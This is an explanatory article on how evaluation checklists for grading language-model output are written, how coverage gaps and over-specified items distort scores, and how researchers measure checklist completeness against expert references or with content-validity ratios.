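# Coverage gaps in human-written and model-generated evaluation checklists

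## How evaluation checklists are written and what a coverage gap does to a score

An evaluation checklist is a list of yes-or-no questions for grading work that has no single correct form, such as a travel plan, a research report or a filled-in spreadsheet. AI researchers use these checklists to grade what language models produce, and also to train the models, with the score as the reward. The practice comes from education, and most papers keep the classroom word "rubric". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric scores dimensions such as clarity and accuracy separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Evaluation checklists are atomic rubrics. Each question is called an item or, in many papers, a criterion.

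Checklists are appealing because they fix in advance what counts. A grader who gives a mark out of ten has to decide what matters, and two graders may decide differently. But anything left off a checklist doesn't count at all. A requirement is something a good answer must do, whether or not any item checks for it. A checklist's coverage is the share of a task's requirements that at least one item checks.

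Grading with a checklist involves three roles. The checklist writer writes the items, the evaluated model produces the answer, and the judge reads the answer and decides each item. People or models can write and judge, and one model often fills more than one role. In a baseline test in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge model first writes its own items from the task and then grades two answers with them. In *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project on grading spreadsheets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the baseline checklists, attempted the tasks along with two other models, and judged every attempt. The roles still need separate names because a mistake in each needs a different remedy. When one model fills all three, it may overlook the same requirement both when writing the items and when answering.

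### The score, and a worked example

The usual scoring rule is a weighted share. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that gathers several published checklist methods, give it in this form:

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and aᵢ is 1 if the judge answers yes to that item and 0 if the judge answers no. Without weights, the score is the fraction of items answered yes.

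Some checklists also carry penalties. The finance and law experts who wrote the items for *PRBench* (2025) gave each one a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, leaving out zero, so that a harmful statement costs points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, extend the formula to cover this: they add up the weights of all the items that apply, penalties included, divide by the total of the positive weights only, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. *ExecRubrics* (2026) has the same denominator. A much harsher rule is in force in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional workbooks whose checklists have 3 to 30 items, about 11 on average. There an attempt passes only if it meets every item. (One trap in the vocabulary: ResearcherBench, a benchmark of AI research assistants, has a "coverage score", which is the weighted share of items that an answer meets. That is a grade for the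 answer and has nothing to do with the coverage of the checklist.)

To see what a gap does, take a task that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, mention in passing, a walking tour for the elderly. Suppose a user asks for a tour of the old town, three hours at most, with at least four sights, for a group of elderly visitors. An invented checklist might look like this:

| Item | Weight | Where the requirement comes from |
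|---|---|---|
| Does the tour last three hours or less? | 2 | The request |
| Does it take in at least four sights? | 2 | The request |
| Does it stay inside the old town? | 1 | The request |
| Does the route avoid stairs and steep slopes? | 3 | The visitors' age |
| Does it include rest breaks with somewhere to sit? | 2 | The visitors' age |

Suppose for now that these five items are the task's only requirements, so coverage is complete. Plan A is a brisk circuit that ends at the City Museum. It meets the first four items but fails the fifth because it has no seated break for three hours. Plan B skips the museum, stops twice at a café and meets all five. Plan A scores 8/10, or 0.80, and Plan B scores 1.00, so the scores rank the plans correctly.

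If we delete the item on rest breaks, coverage falls to four of the five requirements, which is an omission. Plan A then scores 8/8 and ties with Plan B, even though it still has the same defect.

Suppose we restore the rest-break item and add a sixth item, with weight 2, for whether the tour visits the City Museum. The user never asked for the museum, and a good tour can leave it out. Plan B still meets all five of the user's requirements, but its score drops to 10/12, or 0.83, so it fails any pass mark above that. The sixth item is an over-specification. Coverage is still 100 per cent because every requirement has an item, so high coverage does not prevent over-specification.

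| Checklist | Plan A (no rest breaks) | Plan B (good) |
|---|---|---|
| The five items | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Rest-break item deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Museum item added | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both changes | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With both faults at once the order flips, and the tour that wears out its visitors beats the one that suits them.

If a complete list has total weight W and an item of weight w is left out, an answer that fails only that requirement scores 1 instead of (W − w)/W. If a needless item of weight w is added to the complete list, a flawless answer that ignores it scores W/(W + w) instead of 1. That is a loss of about 3 per cent if one of thirty equally weighted items is needless, and 25 per cent if one of four is. The length of the list makes no difference under the all-or-nothing rule of *GDP.xlsx*, where a single needless item would fail Plan B and a single missing one would pass Plan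 A.

An omission can also lower an answer's score. A third plan includes rest breaks but also a climb up a long staircase. It scores 7/10 on the full list. Without the rest-break item, it loses credit for the breaks and scores 5/8, or 0.63.

### Telling a faulty checklist from a faulty judge

Plan A can also get full marks from a sound checklist if the judge makes a mistake. Suppose the checklist has all five items and the plan has the group "pause to admire the cathedral". A careless judge counts this as a rest break and gives the plan 1.00, the score it would get if the item were missing. Similarly, a judge who overlooks Plan B's café stops lowers its score to 0.80, the score it gets from the checklist with both faults. Rewriting the checklist would not fix these mistakes, just as a better judge would not supply a missing item.

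Mistakes of this sort are common enough to matter. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini-3-Flash judge students' answers to college chemistry questions that people had already graded item by item. Its verdict matched the human one in 639 of 819 cases (78.0 per cent), and in 661 (80.7 per cent) after it had seen five graded examples. In another test, on reports from three AI research assistants, Gemini-3-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-4.5 agreed on 78.5 per cent of item verdicts. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer judges may do better. A mismatch with the human grade may also come from the grader's mistake or an unclear item.

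Unclear items make it hard to tell whether the checklist or the judge is at fault. Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task in which a user wants a column of totals added to one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left unchanged. One checklist item is whether any other sheet was modified. An attempt that restyles a header on another sheet may pass or fail, depending on whether the judge counts styling as modification. The item's wording is then partly responsible for what looks like erratic judging. This flaw is neither an omission nor an over-specification.

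*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) defines missing criteria and over-constrained items in terms an annotator can apply. A criterion is missing when the task implies at least one checkable must-have that no item lets a grader evaluate at all. An item is over-constrained when it insists on a particular tool, method, structure or format although reasonable alternatives would satisfy the task. The definition exempts strictness that the task itself imposes, so an item that demands exact field names in a data file is fair if the user asked for them. An item that demands one particular library is over-constrained if the user only wants Python code to read a table.

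Experts may disagree with a judge's score for several reasons. In *APTER*, a training method from Ant Group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts sort such disagreements into real failures of the answer, wrong decisions by the judge, checklist items that were flawed for that question, and defects in the general criteria behind those items. Each category led to a different correction.

A reader can find wrong verdicts and needless demands by going through the record of item verdicts, because a wrong verdict appears next to the answer that contradicts it and a needless demand is written out as an item. An omitted item has no verdict to inspect. In the spreadsheet example of Hasanbeig and colleagues, one attempt fills the new column with live formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as constants, which won't update when someone edits the sheet. Both get a yes on every item because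 no item covers formulas. A reader can find the gap only by comparing the two attempts or by thinking afresh about what the user wanted.

### How people write the items

Many checklist writers work from the task alone. For *PRBench*, experts wrote items for each prompt, and an independent expert then reviewed each one. The reviewers agreed with 93.9 per cent of the items. This is evidence that the items are valid, but it doesn't measure coverage, because reviewers could disagree with an item but had no way to mark a missing one.

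Other projects use two writers and a third person who reconciles their work. For *RubricBench*, two annotators worked independently, without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the items they agreed on. This removes items that reflect one annotator's personal preoccupations, but it may also remove a requirement that only one of them noticed.

Writers also get different instructions about how much to include. Zhang and colleagues asked for the essential conditions, in 2 to 10 items. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) set no number and ask for a "collectively exhaustive" list, with an item for every element of a perfect response, including supporting details. The human-written lists in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) follow the same principle and average 10.4 items for general tasks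 and 18.0 for expert problems in science and mathematics. Exhaustive instructions should reduce omissions, but they also encourage writers to list things a good response doesn't need, such as the museum in the one perfect tour they have in mind.

Researchers disagree about whether the writer should see answers before writing a checklist. Zhang and colleagues kept answers away from their annotators so that the items would follow from the task and not from the quirks of a particular answer. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a checklist by reading it in isolation, because its gaps appear only when it is applied to attempts that differ. Participants in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) refined their criteria and added new ones after seeing outputs, a pattern known as criteria drift. The study does not establish how far they had come to understand the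 task better and how far they were reacting to those particular outputs. Both can happen in the walking-tour case. A writer who reads Plan A may notice that nobody ever sits down, and add an item that belonged on the list from the start. The same writer may like the café in Plan B and add an item that demands a café. Seeing answers helps prevent omissions but makes over-specification more likely, so the better choice depends on which fault would do more harm in a given use.

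Checklists are expensive to produce when experts write them. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for the 5,000 medical conversations in the HealthBench benchmark. That cost is the main reason for having models write checklists instead.

### How models write the items

The method that needs the fewest resources again uses only the task. The prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* has the model work through three steps before it prints anything: identify the type of task and the constraints "explicitly stated in the prompt", sketch what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and write four to seven independently checkable questions. Unstated requirements can enter the checklist only through the sketch, so the checklist depends on how well the model anticipates failures. Changing the prompt helps less than one might hope. In *Are Checklists Really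 Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, including with half as many items, with 50% more items, with possible answers in mind, and with a round of self-revision. No method was consistently best across judges and tasks.

A model can also start from criteria that people supply. Experts working with Wang and colleagues wrote a framework of criteria for each field, with 103 for mathematics. For each new question, a model selects the relevant criteria and turns them into concrete items. The criteria add professional knowledge that the question does not contain, but the checklist will omit any requirement that none of them cover. Zhou and Tan describe related methods that derive items from reviewers' feedback or from sessions in which people think aloud while evaluating.

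A model can also write items by contrast. It gets a better and a worse answer to the same task, or generates answers of varying quality itself, and writes items that capture the difference. Given Plans A and B, it would very probably write an item about rest breaks. If both answers make the same mistake, there is no difference to notice. Hasanbeig and colleagues found that some revisions based on several models' attempts accepted an error that all of those models had made.

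Finally, a model can derive items from a reference answer. For *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted items from the task and an expert's answer. Experts developed the drafts into detailed criteria, mostly 15 to 40 per task, and at least one other expert reviewed them. A good reference answer shows requirements that someone reading only the task might miss, but it also contains choices that its author could have made differently. *Rubricon* (2026) addresses a closely related risk. In its procedure, a model writes a sample response that satisfies the current checklist, and a reviewer flags what is missing. The prompt that turns those flags into new items includes a warning that the sample is "one valid derivation among many" and that a step which matters only on that path should not become an item.

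### Why a list for an open-ended task stays incomplete

The five items in the walking tour example covered every requirement only because the example assumed they did. Explicit requirements, like the three-hour limit, are stated in the task, and a careful writer can check off each one. Implicit requirements follow from the task's purpose or context. Zhang and colleagues give the example of explaining blockchain to one's grandparents, where a good answer avoids jargon even though nobody has forbidden it. Chen and colleagues report that implicit requirements make up 39.4 per cent of all items in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of long research reports.

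The task text limits the number of explicit requirements, but implicit requirements are open-ended because they depend on the circumstances of the people concerned and the many ways an answer can fail them. A tour for elderly visitors may have benches and no stairs but still cross a six-lane road, pass no toilet in three hours, run through the midday heat of August or rely on a café that closed last year. The checklist writer can add an item for each of these problems, but the next answer may fail in a way that no item covers. A single broad item asking whether the tour suits elderly visitors would nominally cover every such failure, but the judge would then have to work out what makes a tour suitable, which the checklist was supposed to specify.

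A theorem in *CARMO* (2024) supports the mathematical argument that any fixed, finite set of criteria can fail to capture quality, though this argument is easy to overrate. The theorem treats each criterion, and true quality, as a function that assigns a number to every pair of task and answer. The weighted sums of n criteria span a space of at most n dimensions, while the space of possible quality functions has more. Some possible quality function is therefore uncorrelated with every criterion on the list, and the best weighted sum predicts that function no better than always guessing its average.

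The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that any user cares about quality as that function defines it. It applies to a single list, such as grammar, accuracy and concision, used for every task. Chen and colleagues conclude from it that the probability of a fixed list tracking true quality approaches zero as tasks grow more diverse, but the proof cannot support this because it assigns no probabilities to quality functions. The theorem is even weaker evidence that a list written for one task is incomplete, since the writer chose the items with that task's purpose in mind. The case for incompleteness there rests on the examples of the road, the toilets and the heat.

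A checklist can fully cover some tasks, or at least part of them. In 39 tasks of *GDP.xlsx*, the checklist pairs an item that requires every member of a set, such as all the codes in a workbook that relate to housebound patients, with an item that forbids any other entry. Any missing code fails the first item and any wrong code fails the second, so together they cover every possible error in the set. This works because someone can write down the correct set beforehand, which isn't possible for a task such as planning a pleasant morning in the old town.

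## Measuring coverage against an expert-written reference checklist

Nobody can list every requirement of an open-ended task, so researchers can only estimate a checklist's coverage. They ask experts to write a reference checklist for the same task, treat it as if it were complete, and measure how much of it the other checklist contains. Most papers that evaluate model-written checklists compare them with an expert's list in some way, according to *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026).

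### From two lists to four numbers

The comparison begins by splitting both checklists into single items. For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues treated every non-empty line as one item. Lists with penalties also need rewording, because "recommends an unsafe dose" and "does not recommend an unsafe dose" check the same thing. Skalnes and colleagues had a model restate each penalised item in the physicians' lists from HealthBench as something a good answer does.

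Next, a person or a model decides which items match. RubricBench uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model receives one generated item at a time, along with the whole reference list, and returns the numbers of any equivalent reference items.

The rest is counting. Suppose there are M reference items, of which H have at least one match, and K generated items, of which U match nothing. Then:

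recall = H / M

unmatched rate = U / K

precision = 1 − U / K

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Recall estimates coverage. Precision is the share of generated items that the experts also asked for. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower one, so a list can't get a high F1 with high recall alone.

For an example, take the five items for the walking tour as the reference: three hours or less, at least four sights, inside the old town, no stairs or steep slopes, and seated rest breaks. Suppose a model writes these eight items for the same request:

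| Generated item | Matching reference item |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the tour take no more than three hours? | Three hours or less |
| 2. Does it visit four or more sights? | At least four sights |
| 3. Is the route free of stairs and steep slopes? | No stairs or steep slopes |
| 4. Is the pace comfortable for elderly people? | None |
| 5. Are the sights close to one another? | None |
| 6. Does the route pass a public toilet? | None |
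| 7. Does it visit the City Museum? | None |
| 8. Does the plan come as a table? | None |

Three items match one-to-one, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The unmatched rate is 5/8, or 0.625, which makes precision 0.375 and F1 about 0.46. The model's list omits two reference items, the old town and the rest breaks.

Adding items to a checklist can raise its recall but never lower it, so a fair comparison of recall needs lists of similar length. *EvalAgent* (2025), which collects criteria from web pages, addressed this by comparing its lists with those of a model required to write 60 criteria and those of a model that wrote 30 and then 30 more. Its own lists recovered human-written criteria at a higher rate than either. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) divides checklist writing into generating a large pool of candidate items and selecting a usable subset. Its subtitle names ranking, not generation,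 as the limit. Where that is true, a finished checklist has low recall because the model generated the missing requirements but didn't select them.

Recall across many tasks can be calculated by averaging the recall for each task or by pooling all the reference items. Suppose the checklist for one task recovers both of its reference items, and the checklist for another recovers 2 of 10. The average of the two recalls is 0.60, but pooling the items gives 4 of 12, or 0.33. Two papers that use different methods can therefore report very different recalls for the same checklists.

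### Same constraint or same topic

Items 4 and 5 in the example are debatable matches, because a comfortable pace is related to rest breaks and sights that are close together will often all be in the old town. If a shared topic is enough for a match, recall rises from 0.60 to 1.00, precision to 0.625 and F1 to 0.77, although neither list has changed. But a slow walk with nowhere to sit would pass item 4, and a compact tour of the harbour would pass item 5, so matching by topic hides omissions that recall is supposed to count.

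Zhang and colleagues use a strict rule for this reason. Two items match only if they would accept and reject the same answers in practice, so "Is the explanation good?" doesn't match "Does it mention concept X?". The rule can produce a false omission when the generated item is stricter than the reference item. If the reference requires breaks and the generated item requires a seated break every twenty minutes, the generated item would catch every plan without breaks, so nothing has been omitted. But the two items don't match under a literal reading of the rule, because the generated item also rejects plans that the reference accepts. The overly strict item therefore adds both an omission and an unmatched item to the figures.

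In financial research, a generated item may not cover an expert's item even if both set the same constraint. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts the expert's item as covered only if the generated item also includes the value the expert expects. An item that requires a report to give a company's debt ratio, but doesn't include the correct figure, does little to help a judge catch a wrong one.

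The choice of matching rule has a large effect on the scores of real checklists. Skalnes and colleagues had three models write checklists for 105 HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' lists. When a model rated each pair of items for similarity from 0 to 9, F1 was around 0.5. When a match required one item to logically imply the other, F1 fell as low as 0.1. The next table covers only the generated items that the answer under evaluation already met, and gives the share whose closest physician-written item reached a given similarity.

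| Similarity of at least | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 69% |
| 5 | 46% | 53% | 41% |
| 7 | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| 9 | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Nearly every generated item somewhat resembles a physician's, but hardly any are the same. The reported precision could therefore take almost any value, depending on the cutoff chosen from this table. However, the three models rank in the same order at every cutoff, so a ranking of checklist writers may be more reliable than the value of any one score.

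Items that the answer failed had a lower share of close matches (28, 34 and 30 per cent at a similarity of 5 or more), so the lists overlapped more on things that the answer already did well. Skalnes and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Terra, the model that wrote the answers, revise them with minimal changes until they met every generated item. After revision for the Opus 5 checklists, the answers met 11 per cent of the physicians' items that they had failed. For the other two checklist writers, the gain was not distinguishable from zero. Recall gives every reference item the same weight, so a checklist can have respectable recall even if most of its matches concern requirements that answers seldom violate.

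### How finely the items are split

One of the reference items combines stairs and steep slopes. If the experts had written it as two items, the reference would have six. Under the strict rule, the model's combined item would be equivalent to neither half, so recall would drop to 2/6, or 0.33. A lenient matcher would count it as covering both halves, and recall would rise to 4/6, or 0.67.

Splitting also matters on the model's side. If the model turned its museum item into three, on visiting the museum, spending an hour there and buying tickets in advance, precision would fall to 3/10. If it asked about the three-hour limit twice in different words, both copies would match and precision would rise to 4/9. (For this reason *RubricRAG* (2026) measures redundancy among generated items separately.)

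One way around the problem is to compare the lists as wholes. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether one list expresses the same concerns as the other, even if the items don't match one to one, and to score recall and precision from 0 to 10. This makes the wording and division of items less important, but the scores are overall impressions rather than counts, so a recall of 6 can't be traced to a particular missing item. A method for medical checklists by Yinzhu Chen and colleagues (2026), which Skalnes and colleagues describe in their survey, is a compromise. For each expert item, a model decides whether the generated list as a whole contains it. Recall then depends very little on how the generated list is divided into items, though it still depends on how the reference is divided.

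### The model that does the matching

A matcher can apply a clear rule badly. Zhang and colleagues repeated their matching with a smaller Qwen model, and the two models agreed on 85 per cent of the verdicts. Annotators who applied the same rule to 200 generated items agreed with the main matcher on 79 per cent. The researchers conclude that their metrics rest on a stable and reliable foundation, but that seems too strong. Most generated items in their tests matched nothing, and if people found a match for 30 per cent of items, a matcher that always returned "no match" would agree with them 70 per cent of the time. Also, if the 21 per cent of items on which the annotators and the main matcher disagreed were all matches that the matcher missed, an unmatched rate of 70 per cent would really be 49 per cent.

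Other researchers avoid language models at this step. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026; method also in the survey by Skalnes and colleagues) convert each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and count two items as a match when the similarity of their lists exceeds 0.7. This gives the same result on every run, but 0.7 is a cutoff like those in the table above, and changing it would change the recall.

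### An early favourable result and what followed

Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) introduced TICK, a prompt for writing a short checklist from an instruction, and compared generated checklists with human-written ones. Their conclusion, also the paper's subtitle, was that generated checklists improve LLM evaluation and generation. According to Skalnes and colleagues, the comparison with human-written checklists had three parts. Cook and colleagues measured how many short word sequences the two lists shared, measured the difference in their number of items, and graded answers from the model Command-R+ with each list to calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

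None of these is a measure of coverage. "Does the route avoid stairs?" and "Does the route include stairs?" share nearly all their words but have opposite requirements. Two five-item lists are the same length even if they share no requirement. Correlated scores are better evidence, since they show that the lists tend to give high scores to the same answers. But if most walking tours without rest breaks also have too many stairs, a checklist that covers only stairs will produce much the same scores as one that covers both stairs and rest breaks. Their scores will differ on a flat route with no rest breaks.

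A result from finance shows that checklist generators can agree similarly well with experts' scores but differ in coverage. Lee and colleagues compared their own generator with TICK and four other methods on three benchmarks with expert checklists. Their generator agreed with the experts' scores about as well as the strongest of the other five, but it stated the experts' expected value for more of the expert checklist items than any of them did.

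When Zhang and colleagues ran TICK on RubricBench, recall was only 26.3 per cent, and 74.1 per cent of the generated items had no match. This doesn't refute the 2024 result, because the two tests differed in almost every way. RubricBench uses tasks selected for their difficulty, a strict matching rule, and reference lists that contain only essentials. But it does mean that the similarity found in 2024 isn't evidence of high coverage on hard tasks.

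### A comparison by hand

Furuhashi and colleagues compared 116 human-written checklist items with 158 generated by GPT-4o, matching them by hand. The tasks came from InFoBench, an instruction-following benchmark with human-written checklists. They counted two items as shared if they meant the same thing and belonged to the same task. For example, the generated item "Does the letter have approximately 250 words?" matched a human-written item on whether the recommendation letter was around 250 words.

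Of the 116 human-written items, 67 (58 per cent) were shared, as were 104 of the 158 generated items (66 per cent). The items that only people had written tended to check the output's format, while those that only the model had written often concerned things that the task did not state but that mattered for judging the answer. One example of the difference, from a task on working productively at home, was an item that checked whether the answer gave guidance on setting goals.

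The 158 generated items do not seem to be complete checklists, so 58 per cent and 66 per cent are probably not the recall and precision of the full lists. The items consist of groups of 56 and 102, the same sizes as the two sets of items that stood out in a separate removal test. Generated items outside those groups might have matched some of the 49 unmatched human-written items, so the recall of the full lists could be higher. The six prompting methods also often produced the same item for the same task, which helps to explain why 104 generated items matched only 67 human-written ones.

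The removal test measured whether individual checklist items brought a model's scores closer to human scores. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored each answer from 1 to 5, with and without a checklist, and Furuhashi and colleagues compared its average over ten runs with the average of three human experts. They selected the checklists that moved the model's score at least 1.5 points towards or away from the human score, then removed the items one at a time. An item was "positive" if removing it moved the model's score further from the human score, and "negative" if removing it moved the score closer.

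All 56 items in the helpful checklists were positive. In the harmful checklists, 599 of 1,472 items (40.7 per cent) were negative, though most made only a small difference. The researchers examined the 102 negative items whose removal brought the score more than 0.9 points closer to the human score. Of these, 75 (74 per cent) matched a human-written item, compared with 29 of the 56 positive items (52 per cent). The researchers also read strongly negative items from this benchmark and a second one, and judged over 85 per cent to be reasonable questions for the task.

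Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human scores are inconsistent, and the experts' scores on InFoBench correlated only modestly, at 0.353 on the easy tasks and 0.519 on the hard ones. But the judge was a small model, and it may have misapplied good items. The test cannot separate these explanations because the same model did all the scoring. Either way, a match with a human-written item is weak evidence that an item will bring scores closer to human judgement.

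### When the reference is incomplete

Each of the 27 positive items without a human counterpart lowers precision as much as an irrelevant item would, even though each moved the model's score closer to the experts' own. The sample is small and comes from very few checklists, but it includes useful items that the human writers had not thought of or had not thought worth including.

The same thing happens in the walking-tour example. Item 6, on the public toilet, is a sensible requirement for three hours with elderly visitors, while item 7, on the museum, is an over-specification. Neither matches a reference item, so the formulas treat them identically. If the experts noticed their oversight and added the toilet to the reference, the model's unchanged checklist would rise from 0.60 to 0.67 in recall and from 0.375 to 0.50 in precision.

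Zhang and colleagues' reference lists contain only essential conditions, so a valid but secondary requirement would usually end up unmatched. Their term for the unmatched rate, "hallucination rate", can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the model invented the items. In a separate analysis, Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each item was and put 17.9 per cent of the model-written items in the lowest of five categories, for irrelevant or invented demands. The unmatched rates in RubricBench are much higher, all above 50 per cent. The two analyses may not cover the same items, and the rater may be lenient towards other models' work, but the size of the gap still suggests that many unmatched items were not invented. The rater also put 10.1 per cent of the human-written items in the lowest category, so some reference items may be over-specifications. A generated item that repeats one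 of those would raise both recall and precision.

Requirements missing from both lists cause the opposite error. Suppose the tour crosses a six-lane road and neither list has an item about traffic. With that requirement in the reference, recall would be 3/6, or 0.50, instead of 0.60. An incomplete reference can therefore make recall look too low or too high, depending on whether the generated list includes the missing requirement. A reviewer can correct some of the underestimate by checking the unmatched items against the task and separating the valid ones from the needless ones. That review would not find the traffic requirement, because it appears on neither list.

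## Judging completeness when there is no reference checklist

Few tasks have a reference checklist, because experts would have to write one for each. Without one, evaluators can compare a checklist only with the task itself. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) has its expert writers use a definition of completeness that needs no reference, under which any answer that meets every item and incurs no penalty must be a good answer. A single poor answer with full marks therefore proves that a checklist is incomplete, though finding only good answers with full marks doesn't prove that it is complete.

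### Content validity

People who set exams have faced the same problem for much longer. A history exam has perhaps forty questions on a year of teaching, and the marks should reflect what a pupil knows about the whole year. Educational researchers use the term content validity for how well a test's questions represent all the material the test is meant to cover. In 1989 Samuel Messick distinguished two threats to a test's validity. Construct under-representation means that the test covers too little of what it should measure (the "construct"), for example because no question deals with a period that took up a third of the year. Construct-irrelevant variance means that marks also depend on something else, such as handwriting.

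*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, from Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applies both ideas to evaluation checklists. An omission is under-representation, while an over-specification adds irrelevant variance. For example, a checklist that requires a visit to the museum gives different scores to two equally good walking tours if only one of them goes there. Other flaws can also add irrelevant variance, such as an item that counts headings instead of checking what is under them.

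### Lawshe's ratio and the items nobody votes on

C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure of whether each item belongs in a test in 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether the item is essential. If n of them vote yes, then:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If four of five panellists call an item essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. It is 1 when everyone votes yes, 0 when the panel splits evenly and −1 when nobody votes yes. Averaging the ratios gives a figure for the whole checklist. Here are invented votes on the walking-tour items, including the needless one about the museum:

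| Item | "Essential" votes out of 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours or less | 5 | 1.0 |
| At least four sights | 4 | 0.6 |
| Inside the old town | 4 | 0.6 |
| No stairs or steep slopes | 5 | 1.0 |
| Seated rest breaks | 4 | 0.6 |
| Visits the City Museum | 1 | −0.6 |

The five items that belong on the list have a mean ratio of 0.76. Adding the museum item lowers the mean to 0.53, so the ratio is good at catching over-specification. But deleting the rest-break item from the original five raises the mean to 0.80, because that item's ratio was below average. The panel votes only on items that are on the list, so the ratio can't show that one is missing.

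Other checks that work without a reference have the same limitation. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits general checklists that judges use for many prompts. Three models check whether each item measures a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be decided from the available record, has concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope. The checklist's structural score is the average over its items. Roy and colleagues count coverage of the relevant behaviours as part of a well-formed checklist, but none of these five checks would detect a missing item. The audit also tests how well a judge using the checklist predicts which of two answers people prefer. An omission could lower that accuracy, but a low figure wouldn't identify the missing item, and the test needs a collection of human preferences.

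### Damaging sound checklists on purpose

The Snorkel AI researchers tested whether measures like Lawshe's ratio can identify what is wrong with a checklist. This experiment is in the revised version of their paper; the first version compared faults in human-written and model-written checklists. They took 60 weighted checklists written by experts, 30 from GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents, and 30 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They applied eight kinds of damage separately to half the items in each checklist, which produced 480 variants. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with a quarter and three quarters of the items damaged, which added another 240. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did any rewriting the damage required, and GPT-5.5 scored all 720 variants and the originals.

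The scores consist of 17 signals, including the mean content validity ratio, ratings of how relevant the items are to the task's objectives, the shares of items that fall into five bands from "core" to "irrelevant", a redundancy score, and item counts. The next table shows how six of the damages affect three of the signals, measured as the mean change from the undamaged version in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. A dash means no statistically significant change.

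| What the researchers did to half the items | Mean content validity ratio | Number of items | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with an easily inflated proxy, such as length | −2.83 | – | −0.38 |
| Make needlessly strict | −2.04 | – | −0.38 |
| Check something the task did not ask for | −1.85 | – | – |
| Merge in pairs | – | −2.47 | – |
| Repeat in other words | – | +2.30 | – |
| Delete | – | −2.30 | −0.38 |

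The other two kinds of damage, vague wording and demanding correctness without giving the correct value, had only slight effects. Oddly, merging items raised their average relevance (d = +1.50), because an item that combines two requirements covers more of the task. Selecting or training checklist writers for high average relevance will therefore reward them for combining requirements.

A simple statistical classifier then predicted the type of damage from the changes in the 17 signals. It was right for 75.0 per cent of the variants with half their items damaged, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Most of its mistakes were confusions between similar faults, such as needless strictness and off-task items. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the damage directly from the task and the checklist, was right in 56.7 per cent of cases. It labelled far too many checklists off-task and recognised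 only 18 per cent of the undamaged ones as sound.

The comparison favours the classifier, however, because it was trained on labelled examples and received the difference between each damaged checklist and its undamaged version. Claude Opus 4.8 was given only one version of each checklist and also had to allow for the possibility that nothing was wrong. The result shows that each kind of damage changes the signals in its own way, but not that the signals would beat a model at diagnosing an unfamiliar checklist, for which no undamaged version exists.

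The panel whose votes go into the content validity ratio is simulated by GPT-5.5, which reads the task, writes five one-line expert profiles, and votes once under each. For a task on reviewing how paramedics handled heart attacks, the profiles included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. Five profiles of one model probably agree more than five people would, and all five may undervalue the same thing. The researchers repeated the measurements in the first three rows of the ratio column with two Claude models and a Gemini model, and found drops of similar size. So the drops don't depend on GPT-5.5, but the votes are still models' estimates of what human experts would call essential.

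### Why deleted items leave so little trace

Deletion is the type of damage that creates omissions. On average it removed 7.3 items, half of a checklist, but neither the remaining items' mean content validity ratio nor their relevance changed significantly. The method even marked fewer items as bad, presumably because the list was shorter.

That leaves the item count, and the researchers could see it fall only because they knew the original number. Someone seeing a seven-item checklist for the first time can't tell whether it should have fourteen. The researchers acknowledge that diagnosis outside their experiment would require norms for healthy checklists. Norms for length would help little, since the checklists in *GDP.xlsx* alone range from 3 to 30 items.

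Representativeness is the signal that the researchers designed to detect under-representation, and it works as follows:

1. Five simulated experts read the task and propose objectives, which the method merges into one list with weights that add up to 1.
2. The experts rate every item from 0 to 3 for how much it bears on each objective.
3. Multiplying the ratings by the items' weights and adding them up gives each objective's share of the checklist's attention.
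4. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these shares and the objectives' weights. This divergence is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

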